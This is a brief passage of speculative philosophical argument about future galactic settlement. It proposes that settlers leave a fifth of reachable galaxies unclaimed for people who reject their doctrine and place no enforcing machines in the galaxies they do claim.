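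People who agree can reduce the harm by leaving room for those who won't. If experience suggested that a fifth of later people would reject the doctrine, as in the model where adherence levels off at 80 percent, the settlers could leave at least a fifth of the reachable galaxies unclaimed and put no machines in the galaxies they did claim to guard the doctrine. They would give up some of the value they hoped to create. But if their reasons were as good as they believed, later people would probably settle much of the unclaimed galaxies in the same way.
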